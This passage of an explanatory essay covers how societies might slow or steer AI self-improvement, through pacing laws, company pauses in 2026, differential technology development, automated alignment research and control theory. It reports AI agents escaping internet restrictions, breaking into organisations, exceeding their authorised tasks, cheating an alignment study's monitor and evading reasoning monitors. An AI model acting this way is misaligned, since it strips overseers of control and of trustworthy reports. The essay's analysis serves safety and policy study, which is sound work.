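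The proposals became more specific on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the frontier. For the speed limit, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* describes pacing of the frontier as safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before going further.

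Chan and colleagues would let governments set conditions for companies, including proper monitoring of automated research, consultation with people outside the company, and a limit on how much a company's systems may gain in capability in a given period. Governments could also require companies to test or run some automated research systems only on isolated networks, so that a system that tried to escape could not reach computers outside the network.

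There are good reasons to prepare such measures early but wait for evidence before activating them. An intelligence explosion may never happen, so imposing every restriction today could needlessly delay useful work. But legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. A government that has already passed the law, trained the inspectors and agreed the procedures only has to decide whether to activate them.

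### Halts, speed limits, triggers and caps

These proposals combine four ways of slowing a process, and each depends on different information.

| Method | How it works | What officials need to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The law forbids a kind of work, for a time or for good | Whether anyone is doing it, including in secret |
| Speed limit | Work continues, with a minimum wait between steps or a maximum gain per period | When each model is finished, what the company uses it for, and how far it surpasses the last one |
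| Conditional trigger | Restrictions begin when an indicator crosses a threshold that officials chose beforehand | The indicator, often enough to catch the crossing |
| Cap on computing power | Nobody may use more than a fixed amount of computing to train a model | Where large collections of chips are, and what work they do |

The simplest proposal to state is a halt. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because officials would have to recognise a superintelligent system before anyone had finished building it. They would probably have to ban an earlier step, such as training above a certain size, which would also block harmless projects.

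A required wait between AI models would slow development proportionally more as development accelerates, because the wait stays the same length while the building time shrinks. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a model, and each model helps build the next in three-quarters of the time. Ten models would take about 453 days, with the last taking only nine. If work on each new model could not start until 14 days after the previous one was ready, the ten would take about 579 days. With a 90-day wait, they would take about 1,263 days, or nearly three and a half years.

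Real companies could weaken this effect by continuing to work with older models during the wait. They could also make each step larger, because a waiting period limits the number of steps but not their size. Chan and colleagues' limit on capability gains would prevent this, but officials would need an agreed way to measure capability.

Conditional triggers impose little burden while nothing is wrong, so they appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses such triggers, adding safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A trigger fails if the indicator arrives late, or if the people who set the threshold move it when it is about to be reached. The temptation to move it is greatest for a company that sets its own threshold.

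Computing power is easier to observe than ideas, because chips are physical objects and large data centres need a great deal of electricity. But a fixed cap on computing power becomes less restrictive as software improves. Chan and colleagues use estimates that better software alone doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. At that rate, the same amount of computing would achieve about six times as much after a year, and officials would have to halve the cap every 4.5 months to keep capabilities from growing. Efficiency might improve more slowly under a cap, because the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some software improvements work well only at large scale.

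### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune reports, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These cases showed that a government can quickly stop the sale of a finished model, but not whether it can slow the development of the next one.

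The companies' own pauses came closer to that. Several involved reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Company and month | What preceded it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the release training; the large run restarted on 28 August |
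| Anthropic, August | Its models' break-ins at three organisations during faulty tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got round internet restrictions | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No date; until OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards |
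| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | The start of training for its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training, from November to January |

It is unclear whether OpenAI's September pause has ended. OpenAI set a condition for resuming and itself decides whether it has met that condition. In internal tests, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks, and OpenAI then shelved it.

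The August pause at OpenAI did not prevent another escape within a month of the large run restarting. This shows that a company can stop, repair one weakness and restart with others still in place, although the two incidents were different and the pause may still have been useful. Anthropic's delay produced clearer results. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Defenders of pacing say people should use the time for this kind of work, but the number of issues does not show how serious they were.

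A company can pause releases without slowing the self-expanding process, because it can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in September that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Anthropic's new 14-day rule does address the process itself. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make later models more capable.

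Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that this is significant. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start, and the company decides what counts as safety work, which the 14-day rule exempts. Anthropic also released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches still believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in the documents for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle these doubts, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

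These pauses therefore show that companies can stop valuable work for weeks and remain in business. They are weak evidence of whether a whole industry could slow down for a year or two, since every company would have to forgo revenue and trust that its rivals were doing the same.

### Objections to slowing down

Delaying a life-saving technology means that some people die before it arrives. Amodei feels this keenly because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Supporters of a slower pace answer that people would still get the benefits later but could not recover from extinction.

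Nobody knows the numbers this comparison depends on, but a rough calculation shows how it works. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, around a third of the world's total. A one-year delay would then mean 20 million more deaths, about a quarter of 1% of everyone alive. Counting only people now living, the delay would be worth it if it cut the probability of human extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, or one percentage point, should accept the delay, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should refuse it. If companies waste the year, the extra deaths still occur and the risk doesn't fall.

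Another objection is that progress held back may arrive all at once, so that people face in one step what they might have handled in several. If governments ban large training runs for two years while manufacturers go on making chips, companies will have far more computing power when the ban ends. Suppose the stock of chips doubles every year and software keeps improving at the rate that Chan and colleagues use. After two years, companies could train a model with four times as much computing power, and better software would make each unit of that power about 40 times as effective. Together, these gains would increase effective computing power about 160 times.

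This argument is strong against a halt that covers only large training runs and ends on a fixed date. It is weaker against a speed limit, under which companies keep building models and society still encounters them one at a time. Governments could also lift a halt in stages, or limit the number of chips as well as their use. The 160-fold figure is probably too high, because researchers need large runs to test some of their ideas, and investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train new models.

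Companies most often object to slowing down because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic warned its investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. One reply is that competition is a reason for common rules, since a law that makes every company wait 90 days leaves them in the same order. Another is that a leading company can withstand losing some of its lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. It still sold shares to the public in November.

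That reply works better within one country than between countries. President Trump has refused to slow down, and Amodei himself calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he still wants to keep advanced chips from China, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Thezvi complains that Amodei has not said whether he would favour a pause that every country joined. Fear of rivals would no longer be a reason to refuse such a pause, so he would have to base any objection on the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

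The power to slow everyone could also serve those who hold it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that uses badly designed rules to hold back every company except a favoured one. Pacing can also look self-serving from abroad. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and hold back China's AI. A leading company also has a commercial reason to favour a rule that keeps everyone at the same speed, because its rivals cannot catch up.

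Lawmakers can reduce this danger by writing thresholds that apply to every company, letting courts review each order to stop work, and making emergency powers expire unless a legislature renews them. These measures don't require the mass surveillance that Bostrom considered, because only a few companies have the computing power to work at the frontier. If training a dangerous system becomes cheap enough for small groups, though, a government that wants to hold everyone to the same speed will have to watch far more people.

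Leaving the process alone also risks concentrating power. Chan and colleagues argue that a state or company that went through an intelligence explosion before anyone else could out-think the courts, legislatures and rivals that are supposed to restrain it. If a government has the power to slow research, citizens can at least debate that power and change the law that grants it, as long as courts and legislatures still work.

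## The view that its direction can be changed while it runs

Governments that cannot agree to slow a self-expanding process may still be able to change what it produces first. Its overall speed depends on thousands of competing companies, laboratories and states, but the order of advances often depends on far fewer decisions, such as which research a ministry funds or which design a company picks for its next product. Amodei expressed the same hope when he said that people can't stop the bus but can steer it.

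### From Bostrom to defensive accelerationism

Nick Bostrom named this strategy "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) quotes the paper's brief description of it and comments on each paragraph. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential. He noted that a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. But he thought people could still influence how fast different technologies developed, and perhaps their order. He recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to advance ahead of new weapons.

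A common objection is that people will eventually build whatever is feasible. Bostrom rejects this, according to *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum. Even if the objection is true, it does not determine when a technology will be built, and ten extra years may be enough to prepare a defence.

The strategy is much older than its name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period, as an early example. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make aggression impractical. Their efforts did not work for long, since the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

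In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and several co-authors, including Sandberg, turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for research policy. They pointed out that one technology can reduce the risk from another by making it safer, by protecting people from its effects or by replacing it. With coal power, for example, engineers can fit filters to the chimneys, build sea walls against rising seas or replace the coal plants with wind turbines. A government that regulates each technology separately may overlook the last two options.

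Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularised a version of the strategy in 2023 as "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc. He was responding to effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible and trusts markets to guide it. Buterin shared much of the movement's enthusiasm for technology but wanted to favour technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies, by contrast, included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. People who agree on the strategy can therefore disagree about which technologies to fund.

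### Why the order matters

Suppose that in ten years, cheap equipment will let a small group make a deadly new virus, and that in sixteen years, public buildings will have air systems that stop it from spreading. If the chance of a catastrophic release is 3% in each of the six years between, the total risk is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. In general, with a yearly risk *h* and a gap of *g* years, the probability of catastrophe is:

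P = 1 − (1 − h)^g

| What happens | Virus equipment arrives | Air systems arrive | Gap | Risk in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | Year 10 | Year 16 | 6 years | 17% |
| Everything takes twice as long | Year 20 | Year 32 | 12 years | 31% |
| Everything takes half as long | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years | 9% |
| The danger arrives twice as fast, the protection only slightly faster | Year 5 | Year 14 | 9 years | 24% |
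| Funders bring the protection forward by three years, and regulators delay the danger by two | Year 12 | Year 13 | 1 year | 3% |

Slowing everything equally makes matters worse here because it lengthens the dangerous period. This is the best argument for changing direction rather than slowing everything down. Bostrom reasoned similarly in 2002 that superintelligent AI could shorten the vulnerable period between dangerous nanotechnology and defences against it. Nielsen objects that AI might help attackers more than defenders. The fourth row shows how that could happen even without any ill will, since workers would still have to install the air filters however quickly AI designed them.

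The example also assumes that the air systems work perfectly. If they only cut the yearly risk to 0.3%, a further 26% risk would accumulate over the following century. For some dangers there may be no good defence. In his essay on wise optimism, Nielsen illustrates this with an easy recipe for creating a large black hole on Earth, though he thinks it implausible. The only protection would be to suppress the research that leads to the recipe, so the strategy would amount to banning that research.

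### Levers

Governments can speed up protective research most directly by paying for it, but they can also promise to buy the result. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion scheme to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which assured manufacturers of customers before they expanded production. A purchase promise suits this strategy because the buyer can specify the protection it wants and leave the method to the companies.

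Liability discourages dangerous products by making their sellers pay for the harm. If the makers of leaded petrol had expected to pay for the damage to children's health, alcohol might have looked like the cheaper additive. Buterin has suggested making the owners of hijacked machines liable too, which would give every company a reason to secure its computers. But liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

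Scientists can also delay a danger by agreeing not to publish. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists, misled by their own faulty measurement, relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Such secrecy is feasible only while few laboratories can do the work.

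A government can get similar leverage from a company that has no real competitors. In 2018, the United States pressed ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for the most advanced chip-printing machines, to restrict sales to China. Nielsen reports that people in the industry find ASML's lead surprisingly hard to copy. He also thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans, which he compares to the locks on a house. Opponents of nuclear power did not stop it everywhere, but they probably made some kinds of reactor too expensive for anyone to develop. This suggests that commercial potential depends partly on public attitudes.

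In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want to change the incentives behind all these choices. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems behave as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues, who study economies that do not depend on growth, argue that companies competing for profit are unlikely to build AI that serves human wellbeing, however good the technical work is, and they propose several remedies.

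- **Caps and taxes.** Governments would limit the energy or computing power that AI uses, or tax it for the environmental damage it causes. Caps would counter the rebound effect, in which a more efficient process becomes cheaper and people use more of it.
- **Ownership.** Leading AI laboratories would become not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership, or countries would develop AI together in an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.
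- **Tools before agents.** Developers would give priority to systems that help people solve particular problems over systems that act on their own. One version is Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it.

The third remedy is differential technology development within AI. Barnett and colleagues argue that systems which replace workers will outcompete tools that assist them, so this remedy probably needs support from one of the other measures.

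Some of the reasoning in *The economic alignment problem* is weaker than its proposals. O'Neill and colleagues warn that developing AI in a growth-seeking economy would train it to pursue exponential growth, but a company that wants to grow can train a model to do something else, such as answer medical questions. The profit motive is also only one source of dangerous competition. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built a vast arsenal of nuclear and biological weapons. Rebuilding an economy around wellbeing would take decades, which may be too slow. But a government could tax energy use or fund non-agentic AI without first giving up on growth.

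O'Neill and colleagues also write that countries keep burning fossil fuels even though renewable energy is already cheaper. A protective technology closes the gap only once people use it, and vested interests can delay that for years.

### Telling protection from danger

To use any of these levers, someone must judge which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives five examples that informed people classify in opposite ways, and each side often calls its own answer obvious. A nuclear force that can survive an attack threatens cities but also deters attack. A missile shield protects the country that owns it but may tempt that country to strike first. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI or let a company influence their thoughts. A government can withhold a vaccine from its enemies, though Nielsen considers vaccines protective on balance. Geoengineering might limit climate change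 or disrupt the Indian monsoon and the harvests that depend on it.

Whether a technology is protective can also depend on when it arrives. A missile shield built before many countries have long-range missiles has a different effect from one built afterwards, when each country's safety may depend on being able to retaliate. A funder therefore has to predict what else will exist when a technology arrives, but Popper argued that nobody can predict future discoveries. Ideas about which technologies are protective have already changed a good deal. In 2002 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early as a defence against other dangers, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now consider work on it protective.

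There are some good replies. The answer is often clear for technologies that already exist, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. Some products are also much harder to misuse than the science behind them. Virology may help both vaccine makers and weapon makers, which was von Neumann's worry, but an air filter can't start an epidemic. A funder can also make some bad choices, as long as the good ones outweigh them. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators regularly reassess each line of work, perhaps using prediction markets. This makes the strategy more like Collingridge's method of keeping choices reversible, but it works best for fairly near problems and less well for the long-range choices the strategy was meant to guide.

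### A century of progress in a decade

If technology keeps accelerating, evaluators will have less time for each judgement. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, they write, the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the Americans would have made a much riskier decision if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

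People would not speed up along with the technology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the first vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results, possibly because of a rule requiring public notice. If technology advanced ten times faster, a month's delay would hold back almost as much progress as a year's delay does now.

Some people who expect superintelligent AI think that only alignment needs attention before it arrives, because an aligned system could solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, searching by hand for new drugs may have little lasting value if AI will soon search much faster. They also think that nanotechnology and techniques for changing human preferences will probably arrive late enough for AI to help with them, although a few people should study them now.

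Other problems may arise before AI can help with them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and a more powerful system developed later could not restore the balance of power if the same group controlled it. AI could also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before anyone has good AI tools for checking them.

Other problems arise late but can only be solved early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and elected politicians stay in office for years. The United States and China might agree today to share power and resources after one of them develops superintelligence, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything. But once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would be very hard to make such a promise credible in advance.

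They also want AI's help to arrive sooner. Developers could collect data for useful systems such as forecasters and fact-checkers, and governments could let civil servants who handle sensitive material use the best models. To show the promise of such help, they cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. However, a system that can do this might also persuade people of false beliefs.

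MacAskill and Moorhouse's most surprising suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion sooner. If researchers made some of the easier software improvements now, fewer would remain for AI to make in one burst, and the peak rate of change would be lower. But an earlier start would also leave less time for treaties, training and the other preparations they recommend. The suggestion makes sense only if a slower peak is worth more than the lost preparation time, and they don't estimate the value of either.

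### Automated alignment research

Alignment research is a protective technology, and AI companies hope to speed it up with the same AI systems that speed up other technologies. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether this could help alignment keep up with AI's abilities. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a larger test in August, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller AI models.

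| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it holds to be false |
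| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at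 mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60% honest answers to 90% has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions before taking a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third therefore scored zero, so an agent had to improve on every test to score above zero.

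Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents did more than exploit the tests they were practising on.

The comparison with people needs more caution. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The researchers' figure is an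 average over six people, and Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

The agents all began with a survey of human research, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy were variations on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single trial, the score fell from 29% to 21%. The agents may therefore still need human guidance, even though they did no better when they started from a researcher's idea.

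For a process to help steer itself, each generation of AI also has to help align a more capable successor. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive, but the two models are close in ability, the unfinished one had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures.

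### Whether people could trust the help

Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute focus more on questions that no test settles, such as whether good behaviour in experiments means that a model is safe to release. They argue that AI systems researching these questions could mislead people without intending to. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after releasing a dangerous system.

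Combining the evidence is also difficult because papers may share errors. Suppose ten papers conclude that a new model is safe, and each had a 30% chance of reaching this conclusion even if the model were dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would wrongly clear a dangerous model is about six in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten would clear a dangerous model if it were false, the chance is at least 10%. Papers by copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share assumptions. In the August study, even the monitor that approved each method was another instance of Opus 4.8.

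Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, they imitated the test format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a method that the study reported. But the rate covers only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

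The monitor could read the reasoning that the agents wrote out before acting. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about this kind of monitoring because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which already reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning.

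OpenAI adds that models of this class could evade its monitors, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It has found no sign that they conceal reasoning inside unrelated text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can behave better while becoming harder to monitor. But people who rely on AI to do safety research need a way to confirm that it still behaves well when its work becomes harder to check, and reading its written reasoning has been one of the best ways to do so.

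One reply is that people can use an AI's work without trusting the AI, as long as they can check the product. Doctors can test a vaccine in trials whether or not a machine designed it, and a program can verify each step of a mathematical proof. People can check a lot of protective technology this way, although trials bring back the delay that AI was supposed to remove. Chen and colleagues expect slow testing to be a problem in alignment research too, because some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Research on these failures could then fall behind capabilities research, where results come faster.

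For questions that people cannot check directly, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI systems that do research a test based on finished projects whose answers they have not seen. People could also break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate until they disagree about only one step, which a person can assess. Bowkis and colleagues warn that current methods of this kind do not handle shared assumptions well. They conclude that these problems need solving before people hand over the most important judgements, but not that automated alignment must fail.

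Developers could also choose to keep their models easy to monitor. Several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, according to Fortune (2026). This design passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning. Such a standard would apply differential technology development to AI design by holding back efficient but opaque models while people learn to monitor them. A company that followed it alone would lose some efficiency relative to its rivals.

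## Whether correction can keep up with growth

When monitors find that an AI system has started to misbehave, people still have to correct the fault before it outgrows their means of correcting it. Control engineers have worked out what this takes in a simple case. Let x stand for how far something has drifted from where people want it. In each period the drift multiplies by a factor a, and people apply a correction u:

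x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

If a is greater than 1, the drift grows unless someone corrects it. With a = 2, it doubles every period. Stabilising the system means keeping x within fixed limits despite this growth and small random shocks.

### How much people need to know

A controller learns about the drift from reports, and each report carries a limited number of bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Before a report arrives, the controller knows only that x lies within a certain range, and growth stretches that range by a factor of a each period. A report of R bits can distinguish at most 2^R cases, so it can narrow the range by at most a factor of 2^R. Reports therefore keep up with growth only if 2^R is greater than a, which is why, under the data-rate theorem, a controller needs more than log₂(a) bits per period to stabilise the system.

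Sahai and Mitter give an example in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. A drift, x, grows by half in each period, and a shock then moves it by up to 0.5 in either direction. The controller is told only whether x is above or below zero, and always pushes it by 1.5 in the direction opposite to the reported sign. If x starts between 0 and 2, growth and the shock leave it between −0.5 and 3.5, and the push brings it back to between −2 and 2. The same reasoning works below zero, so one yes-or-no answer per period is enough to keep x within this range indefinitely, although the controller never learns how large the drift is.

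Controlling a quantity that doubles each period takes only a little over one bit of information per period, and controlling one that grows a thousandfold takes about ten. Any quarterly report contains far more than that, so the amount of information is rarely the obstacle. But the information has to be about the quantity being controlled, and a company could send regulators thousands of pages without revealing whether its models had become more deceptive.

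Reports also have to become reliable soon enough for the controller to use them. Sahai and Mitter show that the usual measure of a noisy channel's capacity is too generous for control, because it assumes the receiver can wait while errors are sorted out. In a control problem, the drift keeps growing while the controller acts on a mistake. They also show that a controller needs as good a channel to keep a system stable as it would to track the same system running away, even though a well-controlled system can look calm from outside, as in Ashby's example of the air-conditioned room.

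A controller can sometimes manage with less information from the system if it knows what kinds of shock to expect. If the drift quadruples each period, the controller normally needs two bits per period. Sahai and Mitter note that one bit is enough if the shock can only be +1 or −1, because the controller then has less to find out.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) describes a version of the theorem in which the information requirements of independently growing quantities add up. Twenty problems that each double every month need a little over twenty bits a month in total. That is a tiny amount of data, but the problems may also need twenty decisions and twenty interventions, and officials run out of time for those much sooner than they run out of capacity to send the data.

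### Corrections that are weak or unreliable

A controller that knows x perfectly can still fail if its interventions have unpredictable effects. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) measures this limit in bits as well. Control capacity is the fastest rate at which a controller can remove uncertainty from a system with the interventions it has. The controller can stabilise the system if this capacity is greater than log₂(a), and cannot if it is smaller. Engineers can use encoding to protect a message from noise, but not to make an unreliable intervention more reliable.

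Suppose that a problem doubles every month, and that each month's intervention either removes it completely or does nothing. If the intervention fails 40% of the time, the average size of the problem shrinks by a fifth each month, since 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If it fails 60% of the time, the average grows by a fifth. The average shrinks only if the intervention works more than half the time. People who also want very large problems to be rare could require the average of the squared size to shrink, in which case the intervention must work more than three-quarters of the time.

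Interventions can also be too strong or too weak. If each one has between half and one and a half times its intended effect, an attempt to remove all of the drift may leave up to half of it, in either direction. If the drift doubles each period, the controller has to intervene every period just to be sure it doesn't grow.

Every real intervention has a maximum size too. Suppose the largest correction removes 10 units and the problem doubles between corrections. A problem of 9 units grows to 18 before the first correction reduces it to 8, and the next two corrections leave it at 6 and then 2. A problem of 11 units is at 12 after the first correction, then 14, then 18, and the controller never catches up. The two problems start only 2 units apart, so a short delay can determine whether correction succeeds.

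### What a delay costs

Correction lag is the time between a problem arising and a response taking effect. If the problem grows at a steady rate in the meantime, it multiplies by:

2^(lag / doubling time)

The table uses doubling times of seven and four months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, researchers have reported that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months, and more recently about every four.

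| Correction lag | Growth if the doubling time is 7 months | Growth if it is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Six months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Two years | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| Five years | 380-fold | 33,000-fold |

The first row roughly matches how quickly AI companies paused some of their own training after incidents in 2026. With a two-year lag, shortening the doubling time by three months makes the uncorrected problem about six times as large.

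In the simple model, a controller that responds late can still keep the drift within limits, but those limits are wider because every shock grows before anyone responds. If the strength of corrections is also limited, a long enough lag lets the problem outgrow the largest possible correction, and control fails. For example, if a problem starts at 1 unit and the largest correction removes 10 units per doubling time, people have about 23 months to act when the problem doubles every seven months, and about 13 months when it doubles every four.

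The analogy between this model and AI is loose in some important ways. Steering AI need not mean holding its abilities at one fixed level, which few people want. A government might be content for them to grow as long as certain harms stayed below a limit. Measured capability is also not the same as error. A system that can complete tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous, and the number depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

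The lag calculation applies only to problems that grow along with the process. A mistake in one company's billing software may stay the same size for years, but a self-copying program grows, and so does a backlog of AI-written code that nobody has reviewed. A flaw that one generation of AI passes on to the next may also grow if later systems build on it. Regulators would need time to find out which kind of problem they had.

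### When growth accelerates

The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time. Economists have a simple model of how the doubling time might shrink once AI systems do all of the research on their successors. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and R for the amount of research effort:

dA/dt = g₀ · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here g₀ sets the starting pace. The exponent λ measures how much more effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The model leads to acceleration in four steps.

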